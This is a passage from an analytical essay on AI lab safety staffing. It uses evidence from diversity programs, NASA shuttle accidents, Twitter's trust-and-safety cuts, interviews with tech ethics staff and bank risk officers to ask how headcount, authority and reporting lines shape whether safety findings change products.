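American employers must report every year how many of their managers are women or belong to ethnic minorities. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, used these reports to follow 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They asked personnel managers which diversity programs each workplace had adopted and when, then compared each workplace with itself before and after adopting them. This removes the influence of anything that stays the same at a workplace, such as its industry or a long-standing sympathy for diversity.

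The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group, where the study found a statistically significant one.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Diversity training for managers | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | no clear change | −8% |

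The absolute changes were small. In the average workplace that appointed diversity staff, the share of black men among managers rose from 2.1% to an estimated 2.4%. Still, staff and committees helped all three groups, while training and ratings did not. Kalev and colleagues argue that a goal that is everyone's responsibility gets lost among sales targets and production quotas unless a specific person or group keeps checking on it. In line with this, training did more for white women in workplaces that had also made someone responsible for diversity.

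The study supports having somebody in charge, but it can't show what a bigger department would add, because it only compares workplaces with full-time diversity staff to workplaces without any. The committees did more than full-time staff for women and about as much for black men. Their members already had other jobs in the company, so an outsider counting full-time diversity staff would have missed them.

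If a new chief executive appointed a diversity officer and promoted more women in the same year, the officer would get undeserved credit. To check for this, the researchers tested whether diversity had already begun to change two or three years before a program started. The results held up, although such tests can't rule out every coincidence.

According to Kalev and colleagues, a 1999 study by Edelman and Petterson found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own, but that they expanded recruitment programs aimed at women and minorities, which did increase it. Kalev and colleagues therefore measured recruitment programs separately and still found that staff had an effect. The studies differ on whether staff achieve anything beyond the recruitment programs they start. If Edelman and Petterson are right, an outsider would learn more from a list of the programs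 a department has started than from its size.

The data also bear on what might happen if a law required every lab to employ safety staff. The government orders its contractors to make a named person responsible for affirmative action, with authority and access to top management. Full-time diversity staff raised the odds for black women by about 8% at contractors and 23% at other workplaces, and for black men by about 10% and 27%. Perhaps staff achieve less when an employer hires them because of a legal order. But contractors may also have already had someone doing the job, which would leave less for extra staff to do. For white women, the difference between contractors and other workplaces was not statistically significant.

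Seniority doesn't guarantee results either. *The Impact of Chief Diversity Officers on Diverse Faculty Hiring* (Bradley, Garven and colleagues, 2018) recorded when each of 462 American universities first appointed a chief diversity officer at the level of vice president or above. Outside historically black universities, the share with such an officer rose from 5% in 2001 to 68% in 2016. The paper found no significant increase in the hiring of professors or administrators from underrepresented minorities. Some of its estimates for professors hired directly into tenured posts were negative, the largest being a fall of 5.6 percentage points.

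The version that Bradley, Garven and colleagues published in 2022, with data up to 2019, makes it less likely that the finding of no significant effect was due to noisy data. Its confidence intervals for the immediate effect "tightly contain zero", which rules out a large immediate effect, and its estimates for the first four years are small.

Chief diversity officers had little control over hiring, because departments choose their own professors. They also faced a shortage of candidates. In 2016 members of underrepresented minorities earned 14% of the doctorates awarded to US citizens and permanent residents, and 6% of those in physics and astronomy. The study can't separate these two explanations. If the shortage was the main obstacle, even an officer with a veto over every appointment would have achieved little.

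Bradley and colleagues also found that less research-intensive universities tended to appoint such officers when the top research universities did, and followed each other less closely. Meyer and Rowan would expect this if universities create the post to look legitimate, but a university that wanted to learn from the leaders might do the same.

### After the cuts

If adding safety staff improves results, cutting them should make results worse. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program" because it had heard many hours of testimony in which nobody mentioned NASA's safety staff.

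NASA declared the shuttle operational after its first test flights, and apparently expected routine flights to need less safety work. Staff left the safety and quality offices at Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, and NASA reorganized the offices at its headquarters and transferred people out of them. The shuttle was flying more often, and each flight produced more problems to track. The chief engineer at headquarters, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. Their work on the shuttle's reliability and quality added up to about a third of a full-time job, with one person spending 25% of their time on it and another spending 10%.

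The remaining staff missed a pattern that was fairly easy to see. The joint that later failed had O-ring trouble once in the first nine flights, then on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last. Nobody had put these numbers together. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance told the commission that if his staff had done so, "the data just jumps off the page". The commission found that the cuts had seriously limited what the safety offices could do, but its chapter on them doesn't say how many people NASA had cut, so it gives no minimum comparable to SENIC's one nurse per 250 beds.

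More staff would probably have raised the chance that someone noticed the trend, but they would have done less to get problems reported and acted on. In 1983 NASA had stopped requiring its centers to report most flight-safety problems to the shuttle program's managers, a change that Johnson Space Center's own safety director had submitted. None of Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 reached those managers. The safety offices at Marshall and at the launch site answered to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. In a teleconference the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against flying in the cold, but nobody had invited NASA's safety staff. NASA launched even though people had already found and reported the hazard.

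The commission recommended a new safety office with enough staff, direct authority across the agency, and a head who reported to NASA's Administrator. The agency set one up, but after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators again found serious faults in NASA's safety organization.

After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, the company cut its trust and safety staff worldwide by about 30% and the engineers among them by about 80%. It took 20% longer to respond to users' reports of hateful posts and 75% longer for reports about direct messages. These figures come from answers that Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, legally required from the company and published in January 2024.

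This comparison covers one company before and after a takeover that changed much else, including its rules on who could have an account. Response time also doesn't measure harm, since a fast response can be wrong. But the result is what we would expect, because each moderator can review only a limited number of reports a day. When a third of them leave, the queue gets longer unless software takes over their work or fewer people complain. An outsider can learn more from headcount about work that arrives in a queue than about the search for an unknown fault, where a second team using the same methods may find nothing the first one missed.

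### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan's *Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work* (2019), a paper on workplace safety, helps to explain how a safety department can grow while people remain just as likely to get hurt. "Safety work" is whatever an organization does in the name of safety, such as audits, training sessions, risk assessments and meetings. The "safety of work" is how well the organization protects people from harm while it does its ordinary business. Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds:

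- social safety, which expresses and reinforces the belief that safety matters
- demonstrated safety, which shows outsiders that the organization is safe
- administrative safety, which creates and maintains the rules and procedures for safety work
- physical safety, which changes the tools, the surroundings or the work itself

Only the last of these changes the work directly. The others may lead to such changes, but they can continue for years without doing so because they meet other needs. For example, an audit report can reassure a regulator and a board even if no machine operator does anything differently, and its writers may reasonably ask for another colleague to help with the next report.

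Hospitals seem to have partly followed this pattern after SENIC. In 1976 the body that accredits US hospitals began to require an infection-control program. According to CDC, a 1983 survey found that hospitals had substantially increased surveillance and control, but many still lacked enough nurses, a trained physician or reports to surgeons. The follow-up study *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985) found that the share of hospitals giving surgeons their own infection rates had fallen from 19% to 13%. Over the same years, the share of infections that programs prevented nationwide rose only from 6% to 9%, when 32% could have been prevented.

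The reason that practice declined while others grew is unclear. One guess is that counting infections offends nobody, while telling a senior surgeon that his patients do worse than a colleague's can cause conflict. If so, safety departments will tend to expand the activities that meet the least resistance, which may not be the ones that prevent the most harm.

Writing a longer test report is safety work at an AI lab. The product itself becomes safer if the report leads engineers to retrain the model so that it no longer helps with a dangerous procedure. A lab that doubles its testing staff might publish twice as many pages without making any more such changes.

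### How much of this carries over to AI labs

These cases suggest that a safety function fails below some minimum size, and that above it extra people add little unless they have authority and their findings reach the people who do the work. The evidence for the minimum is stronger. Hospitals needed roughly one nurse per 250 beds, the shuttle had a third of a person at headquarters, and employers did better with some diversity staff than with none. No study here compared an adequate team with one twice its size under the same conditions, so the weak returns above the minimum are an inference, based mainly on the chief diversity officers, whose rank brought no measurable change, and on the hospitals that became busier without preventing many more infections. Research on bank risk officers also suggests that their standing within the bank matters.

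SENIC's ratio divides staff by beds, a rough measure of how much the staff must watch over. A share of total employees, such as Olson's 3.4%, doesn't measure that. A better denominator would be the number of major models a lab releases in a year for dangerous-capability testers, and the number of users for safeguards staff. If a lab with 25 testers goes from two major releases a year to five, it drops from 12.5 testers per release to five without dismissing anyone. NASA made a similar mistake when it let safety staff leave as flights became more frequent, and so did TD Bank when it held down spending on money-laundering controls while its business grew.

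Nobody knows the minimum for a lab. SENIC could find one for hospitals because infections are common. The number of cases needed in each of two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of harm in the two groups. If 5% of patients catch an infection and a program cuts this by 32%, to 3.4%, the formula gives about 2,500 patients per group. (A real study needs more, because patients in the same hospital share its doctors and its germs.) Now suppose that a lab with few safety staff has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that a larger staff would halve it. The formula gives about 2,300 years of lab operation per group. With two labs in each group, the study would take more than a thousand years.

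Counting smaller incidents would make the numbers manageable, but only if all labs counted the same things. *Feeding back surveillance data to prevent hospital-acquired infections* describes how much effort this took in hospitals. No single record reliably shows whether a patient caught an infection in the hospital, so the CDC wrote definitions that combine clinical and laboratory information, and it has to train people to use them. It also adjusts rates for risk, since patients in intensive care catch more infections regardless of the quality of nursing. AI labs have no agreed equivalent. One might report every successful attempt to get around its filters, while another reports only those that led to harm. A fair comparison would also have to adjust for what each model can do and how many people use it.

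Without agreed definitions, a lab with more testers may look worse, like the hospitals that recorded more infections because they had more people looking for them. If one lab publishes 40 dangerous behaviors in its new model and another publishes five, the first may have a more dangerous model or better testers. Ranking labs by the number of problems they publish would give both a reason to test less thoroughly.

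These lessons apply most directly to safeguards staff who handle abusive accounts and users' reports, because that work arrives in a queue and labs could publish response times and error rates much as X had to. For dangerous-capability testers, the lesson is mainly SENIC's combination of enough people for the workload, someone senior who understands the results, and reports that reach the engineers who train the model. The hospital results apply very little to alignment researchers, whose work may help only with models that don't exist yet.

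Labs could measure how well their testing works without waiting for a catastrophe. Software engineers have long planted bugs on purpose to estimate how many their tests miss. A lab could plant hidden faults in several models, give them to teams of five, ten and twenty people, and count how many faults each team finds. The counts would give an estimate of *q*, the chance that one person finds a given hazard, and would show how quickly adding people stops helping. The lab could also track how many of the real problems its testers report get fixed before release, to learn how often findings lead to changes.

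## How safety staff get a product changed

A tester who finds a dangerous behavior in a model can rarely fix it alone. Someone on a product or training team has to retrain the model, add a filter or postpone the release, and that person already has a deadline.

The best evidence on what happens next comes from interviews with staff inside technology companies, which researchers have conducted since 2019. Most of the interviewees worked on ethics or fairness, for example checking whether a product works as well for one ethnic group as for another. The main studies of these staff use interviews from 2023 or earlier, so they describe the companies as they were then.

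### Winning people over one by one

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on ethics at technology companies. Product teams were mostly friendly and said they would be happy to help. But the ethics workers usually had no authority to require changes and no budget to pay for them, so getting a change made depended largely on whether the particular team was willing to cooperate.

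Ali and colleagues call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for each change themselves. Dave (the names are pseudonyms) asked around to learn whose opinion counted on a team, so that those people would be in the room when he presented his results. Kate learned the team's jargon, offered to help it make a better product, and very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics". Ayesha needed engineers' help but had to be careful not to message them too often.

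Headcount doesn't show how much time safety staff spend keeping track of product teams' work. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports on interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies, held between February and July 2023. Engineers and scientists on the ethics teams spent part of their time cultivating contacts, because otherwise they might not learn what the product teams were building. If 20 testers each spend one day of a five-day week on this, the lab has the testing time of 16 full-time testers.

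Safety staff also lose contacts when a company reorganizes, which Ali and colleagues' interviewees said happened often. James, an intern, had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects people had already tried. A lab may have 200 safety staff both before and after a reorganization, but many of them may no longer know which engineer to call.

Seniority helps too. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019, and several thought their concerns were heard because they were senior. More than half of the 26 worked on their projects alone, and 11 did so as volunteers outside their official jobs. A count of people working full-time on responsible AI would have missed the volunteers and given a senior employee the same weight as a new graduate.

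### Arguments that work, and what they cost

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff relied on three arguments to get products changed. Whichever argument they used, problems that didn't fit it tended to be dropped.

| Argument | Why it works | What drops off the list |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires it, or soon will | A company lawyer can overrule reluctant executives | Harms that no current or likely law covers |
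| It makes the product better | It fits the product team's own goals | Problems that affect few users, and fixes that make the product less popular |
| There is a crisis | Managers briefly give ethics staff more control | Harms that have not yet caused a scandal |

One interviewee, a manager on an ethics team, said that if a fairness fix hurt the product and skipping it carried no near-term legal risk, there was "virtually no way" to get it done. Another had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the team shifted to legal compliance. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's habit of releasing the simplest version of a product that works.

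The second and third arguments work poorly for severe risks. A model that explains too much about growing viruses may work well for paying customers, and by the time there is a crisis it may be too late. The legal argument is more promising, since California now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. But a tester who finds a hazard that the framework doesn't mention would still have to persuade people.

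Ethics staff also had more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. One team got a fairness measure built into the system its company used to compare versions of a product, but couldn't make anyone act on the results. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures joined a major launch three months before release. The scientist recalled being told "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think" and then being asked to do their best.

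### The product manager's view

Ethics staff generally saw product managers, who set a product team's priorities and schedule, as the people to convince. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. All the participants used generative AI in their work or were building it into products.

The managers mostly saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by their superiors. They did small things on their own initiative, such as keeping private data out of a chatbot, but needed support from above for audits, bias tests and product delays. Even if an ethics worker persuades a product manager, the manager may be unable to postpone a launch without that support.

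In the survey, commitment from leaders and written principles and policies were each associated with every responsible practice. The strongest link was between having a policy on generative AI and deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with an odds ratio of about 14. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would imply that about 43% of people with one did, which is nearly nine times the share, not 14 times.

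The survey can't show that the policy causes the testing, since a company may introduce both as part of one plan. The respondents also reported their own behavior, and many worked in fields unlike AI development, such as manufacturing and retail. Google funded the study. Still, the results suggest that outsiders should pay attention to what a lab's executives, and not only its safety staff, ask of product managers.

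### Where a concern gets lost

Many concerns come up too late for thorough fixes. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end of development. This person had therefore stopped spending much time recommending deeper remedies, such as collecting new data, and concentrated on fixes that were still possible. Another expected product teams that left out the ethics staff to choose a "band-aid" nine times out of ten. At one company, staff added a list of blocked words before a public demonstration, and the list broke other systems.

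The test reports that labs publish with their models can give outsiders some sign of how early safety testers got involved. A report may give the date testing began and describe problems in early versions that engineers fixed with further training. If it describes only filters and usage rules added shortly before release, the testers may have come in late. This is weak evidence, because a filter is sometimes the best remedy and labs leave a lot out of these reports.

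A concern can also go unaddressed because fixing it doesn't count towards anyone's targets. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork and interviews with 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it a personal mission. At nearly every meeting of such people that the researchers attended, someone said it was hard to get ethics into annual staff reviews. Employees' rewards depended on revenue, launches and clicks. James, the intern in Ali and colleagues' study, had to look for proof that leaving a feature alone would cost the company more money than restricting it, but he never saw anyone find such proof.

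Labs rarely publish how they review their staff, but job advertisements give some idea. An advertisement for a product manager might list safety results among the manager's responsibilities, or only growth and speed of delivery. Executives' bonus terms, where a company discloses them, are better evidence because money depends on them. A target can also distort the work, as the charity that counted beneficiaries found. Product managers would have a reason to keep testers away if a lab rewarded them for having few reported hazards.

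Safety staff may also lack information about a launch or access to the product. An interviewee in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said some product teams kept release dates secret from the ethics staff. Another interviewee's team couldn't get a version of the product that behaved like the one customers would use, and had to write programs to collect the product's outputs. Staff in this position may test the wrong thing or finish after the launch decision.

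The most useful sign of good access is a clear statement that testers examined the version the lab released, with its final safeguards, and that the decision-makers had the results beforehand. Sworn testimony or internal documents can also show who attended the launch meeting, though attending doesn't give someone a veto. If a lab lets its own employees use a model weeks before the public launch, the meeting that matters may be an earlier one that nobody outside the lab knows about.

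Responsibility can be so scattered that everyone assumes somebody else is handling the problem. Peter, a product manager in Smith and colleagues' study, trusted that colleagues had already approved the AI tools he used. Siva, a director in Ali and colleagues' study, had never consulted his company's fairness team and thought that each product team had its own standards. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are not a representative sample, but a safety team can't be getting many changes made through product managers who have never heard of it.

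Sometimes a product team knows about the ethics staff but prefers its own judgment. Ahlawat and colleagues heard of teams that made ethical decisions without consulting the ethics staff, who sometimes had to redo the fixes. Metcalf and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the industry's faith in meritocracy and technical solutions. Engineers who believe that the most talented people are already building the product have little reason to ask a separate team how to make it safe.

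An outsider can check for scattered responsibility by seeing whether a lab's safety framework names someone who must act on each type of finding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 75% for its rules on release decisions. Under those rules, the chief executive or someone they choose decides after receiving recommendations from an internal safety group. The evaluation found it less clear when such decisions happen and whether anyone revisits them. Naming the final decision-maker is useful, but a tester also needs to know who will take a finding to that person.

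Finally, people may keep quiet because they are afraid for their jobs. Sam, who had worked at a big technology company, told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to argue loudly for slowing down. Dave had started the ethics work at his company but left because he expected to become a whistleblower without protection. Ali and colleagues found the pressure worse for people from marginalized groups, who often cared most about the harms. Product managers also have their careers to consider, and one told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended heavily on releasing things.

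A lab can publish a way to report concerns anonymously, promise not to retaliate, and free former staff from agreements that forbid criticism. Such promises are easy to make, so there is better evidence that staff can speak freely when current employees disagree with the company publicly, under their own names, and still work there a year later. If outsiders see no open disagreement, they can't tell whether the staff are afraid to speak or content.

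### Do these findings apply to today's labs?

No study published by December 2026 seems to have followed the work of safety staff at the most advanced labs in this way. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, covering research up to August 2025. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places researchers still need to study.

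The closest recent studies address different questions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading labs, and another four had previously. The interviews were about what would happen if AI took over AI research, and the study did not trace how safety findings led to decisions. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) covers developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. It mentions an ethics board at IBM but does not assess how well the board dealt with the risks of agents.

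The gap exists partly because few people who write about AI safety study organizations. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that only about 1% studied people. Interviews are also hard to get. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to get 25 interviews. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many of those who refused cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

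With so many refusals, the people who did talk may not be typical. Frustrated employees may be more eager to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are, but the most frightened employees probably refuse, which would make companies look better. The researchers also found many participants through earlier ones, so friends with similar complaints could look like independent witnesses. Nobody can say which of these effects is larger.

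More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. But most of the studies relied on what people said in interviews, which weakens the evidence. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people while they work.

The situation may have improved over time. Deng and colleagues found that studies since 2023 describe more specialized jobs, regular tests and formal reviews than earlier ones did. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed already worked under such a system, in which products had to pass several checks before release. They said senior leaders read the documents closely and asked about data that looked hand-picked. Even under this system, the product team usually made the final decision.

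Testing for severe risks also differs from fairness work in ways that could make it easier or harder to get a product changed. A lab releases a few major models a year, so its testers have far fewer launches to track than an ethics team at a company with hundreds of products. Many lab leaders also say publicly that they worry about catastrophes, and testers can cite those statements when they ask for a change. But a fairness problem may require a change to only one feature, which a friendly relationship with an engineer may be enough to secure. A model that could help someone make a weapon may require a delay to the company's most important product, and the same relationship may be nowhere near enough to get that.

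The interviews are therefore more useful for finding where influence might fail than for estimating how often it does. None of the main studies counted how many concerns staff raised and what share of them changed a product, so they can't supply the last factor in the chain of probabilities. The staff may not know that share either. Interviewees often told Ahlawat and colleagues that they had little insight into what product teams finally decided.

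### Influence that leaves no trace

A lab's defenders could reply that all these signs miss informal influence. An engineer who trusts a tester may fix a problem after a casual conversation, without a meeting, report or veto. The interviews partly support this. Ali and colleagues found that persuasion sometimes succeeded, and Kate's method would hide her successes, because a product team that accepts her advice will remember the change as a product improvement. In several organizations that Rakova and colleagues studied, volunteers investigated possible bias in models before release, and their findings led the companies to create full-time teams.

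Safety staff can influence a product without saying anything. Ahlawat and colleagues found that where companies had a regular review, product teams expected it and had to think about possible harms in advance. A reviewer who never rejects anything might therefore be useless, or might be deterring teams from submitting dangerous products. Partial successes are just as hard to see. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics staff wanted to block certain sensitive requests. The product team kept that feature but accepted stricter limits elsewhere, and a user would have noticed only that the feature was still there.

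The lack of any public sign that safety staff changed a release is only weak evidence that they had no influence. But a lab's claim that its safety staff work informally gives outsiders nothing to check. The lab could support the claim by describing a few cases afterward, with the date of the finding, the model's behavior before and after the change, and the team that made it. It wouldn't have to name the people involved or publish dangerous details.

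Informal influence is also uneven. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff worked closely with teams that cared and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't, so the response to a problem could depend on where it arose. If persuasion works four times out of five, independently each time, a lab with five serious findings has about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) of acting on all of them. That may be tolerable when the next version of the product can fix the last one's mistakes, but a new version can't undo the harm if a model has already helped someone make a weapon.

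## Reading the reporting lines

A tester who can't persuade a product team can take the problem to her manager, but the outcome depends partly on whom that manager works for. The chain of managers above her, called her reporting line, sets her pay and tasks, decides whether to promote her, and often controls which meetings she attends and which model versions she can test.

They also pass her findings upward. Her twelve-page report on the virus problem may shrink to a paragraph in her manager's weekly update and then to one line in a summary for the chief executive. If each manager has an 80% chance of passing on the warning at full strength, it gets past three managers only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because a research director who has promised a launch in March may sincerely believe that a borderline result is noise.

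A head of safety who reports to the chief executive will probably get a hearing, but may have no power beyond that, such as the right to block a launch.

### Reconstructing a line from outside

Labs seldom publish charts of who manages whom, but an outsider can piece together part of one from several kinds of document.

| Document | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Who receives test results and who decides on a release | It covers the formal route for results, not who sets the testers' pay |
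| Job advertisement | Which division a new tester would join, and sometimes under which manager | Recruiters may reuse old text after a reorganization |
| Securities filing | The executive officers, the board's committees and the top salaries | It stops a level or two below the chief executive |
| Company statement or leaked memo | What changed, when, and who is in charge now | It may leave out the previous arrangement |

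Suppose a lab's framework sends test results to a safety committee that advises the chief executive. The lab advertises for a biology tester in the division that trains the models, and a filing lists that division's head, but nobody from safety, among the company's executive officers. The tester can send the committee an alarming result without going through the training division, but that division still decides her salary and promotion, and her boss's boss will know she sent it.

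It helps to find the lowest-ranking person who manages both the testers and the people who want to launch. If that person is the chief executive, a dispute in which neither side gives way will reach the top of the company, but a vice president may settle it without anyone more senior hearing of it.

Filings are the best source on pay, but only companies with publicly traded shares have to disclose it, and in the United States only for their five highest-paid executives. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that OpenAI was preparing to go public. If it does, outsiders will be able to see whether any of its five highest-paid executives is responsible for safety.

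### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Banks have published this kind of information for decades, so researchers can compare it with the banks' later losses. Many banks have a chief risk officer, who tries to limit risk across the company while traders earn bonuses for taking it.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether these officers restrained their banks. Their rival hypothesis was that banks appointed risk managers without real power, merely to satisfy supervisors. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored a bank's risk function on six points:

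- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- their pay, without stock and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average at other banks

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six measures into one index, using weights that a statistical method derived from the data. They then compared the index with each bank's tail risk the following year, meaning the average fall in its stock price on the worst 5% of trading days. Across different banks, a rise of one standard deviation in the index went with 5.4% lower tail risk, equivalent to an average fall of about 4.4% instead of the typical 4.7%. When they compared each bank with itself over time, tail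 risk was 13.2% lower, equivalent to a fall of about 4.1%. In 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk.

The share of the banks with a risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, so having one stopped being informative. The pay ratio is also less precise than it looks, because banks disclosed the officer's pay only if it was among their five highest. That happened in about a fifth of cases, and Ellul and Yerramilli had to estimate the rest from other executives' pay.

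When they tested the parts of the index separately, banks with a higher pay ratio before the crisis tended to have better profits during it, but the lower tail risk seemed to come mainly from better oversight by the board. Neither part alone predicted tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. An outsider who knew only that a lab paid its head of safety well could conclude little from that.

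The relation could also arise without the risk officer doing anything. A cautious bank may appoint a powerful risk officer, but it would have bought fewer dubious mortgages even without one. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in later years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate two explanations: strong risk management made banks safer, or cautious banks were more likely to adopt it. They predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, which the bank's own caution shouldn't have affected. The predicted index was still associated with lower tail risk. The method would fail if banks of similar size had come to share an attitude to risk as well as an organizational structure.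 Ellul and Yerramilli thought both explanations were partly true and very hard to tell apart.

Their index leaves out the reporting line. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected data on 372 American banks for 2006, the last full year before the crisis, and had reporting-line data for 85 of them. The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had some other arrangement or no chief risk officer.

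From July 2007 to December 2008, the average bank among the 85 lost 26% of its stock market value. After allowing for differences in size, capital, loans and other features, Aebi and colleagues found that, compared with the 72, banks whose officer reported to the board did 24 percentage points better and banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did 28 points worse. For a bank that would otherwise have lost 26%, those gaps correspond to losses of 2% and 54%.

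Effects this large from 13 banks deserve some suspicion, since one or two unusual banks could account for much of them. The second result is also odd. Aebi and colleagues argue that a chief executive who wants growth may neglect what the risk officer says. That could explain why these banks did worse than those whose risk officer reported to the board, but it hardly explains why they did worse than banks whose risk officer reported to someone more junior, or that had no risk officer. All six officers sat on their bank's executive board, so they didn't lack rank. Across the study, a seat there made no significant difference to stock returns.

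Crisis losses can't have caused reporting lines that already existed in 2006. But a cautious board might have asked to hear from the risk officer directly and also kept the bank out of trouble in other ways. Aebi and colleagues had no statistical method that could rule this out.

A reporting line to the board helps only if the board follows risk closely and wants less of it. In the same study, banks with a risk committee had worse returns than banks without one unless the committee met at least six or seven times a year. Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks into risks that shareholders liked at the time. The conflict between shareholders' interests and safety could be sharper at a lab. A bank's shareholders lose money when it takes too much risk, but if a model helps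 someone make a weapon, most of the victims will own no shares in the lab.

### Safety offices paid by the programs they checked

NASA's safety staff had a similar problem, even after the agency set up a headquarters safety office in response to the Challenger accident. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that the agency had never made its safety organization independent.

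The head of the new office had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and that work still depended on other programs and centers for money. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office had warned that safety offices at NASA's field centers got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check, and had recommended central funding. NASA didn't adopt it, and the board found the same problems 13 years later. An outsider who saw a separate headquarters safety office on the 1990 organization chart might have thought the problem was solved.

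NASA's safety offices depended too much on the shuttle program, but the engineers who studied the foam damage while Columbia was in orbit had too little contact with the program's managers. Their team had good leadership and the right expertise, but its mandate was unclear. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the lack of a direct connection between the team and the managers running the mission was the most compelling reason that communication about the foam was so poor.

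### The case for independence

Many banks divide responsibility for risk using a model called the three lines of defense. The people who make and sell the product manage its risks from day to day. Risk and compliance teams advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board rather than to management. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed that AI companies adopt the model.

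The auditors are there because most directors work part-time and know mainly what the executives tell them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief auditor tells it how far to trust that account. At a lab, auditors could ask why nobody had tested for a certain capability, sit in when researchers discuss worrying results, or check whether the lab followed its own safety framework. Such a framework can require a lab to pause if its safeguards are inadequate, which gives the people who would have to pause a strong incentive to find them adequate.

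Few of a lab's safety staff would be auditors under this scheme. Schuett notes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see risk management as their job, and he thinks companies should probably not ask them to monitor how others manage risk. So a lab could have 200 safety staff but nobody whose job is to check whether its safety procedures work.

The evidence that the three lines reduce risk is thin. In a 2015 survey, 75% of internal auditors who knew the model said their organization followed it, but Schuett found no good study of whether it works. The evidence on internal audit alone is a little better. For example, in a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, though a perceived fall may not be a real one.

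Independence also has drawbacks. Outsiders to a project may see only what the project team shows them, and they may not know enough to challenge it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that the most informative audits are also the most disruptive. Auditing a model's behavior gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release, and its results soon go out of date. Auditing who can make which decisions and how warnings are passed on takes fewer resources, and the results stay valid for longer. The paper estimates that major model releases are about 110 days apart, so a yearly audit would come after about three releases.

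Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate, and the results must go to the board or a similar body. The code does not specify who does the checking. An outsider can ask a lab whether that person also works for the executive in charge of research.

### The case for embedding

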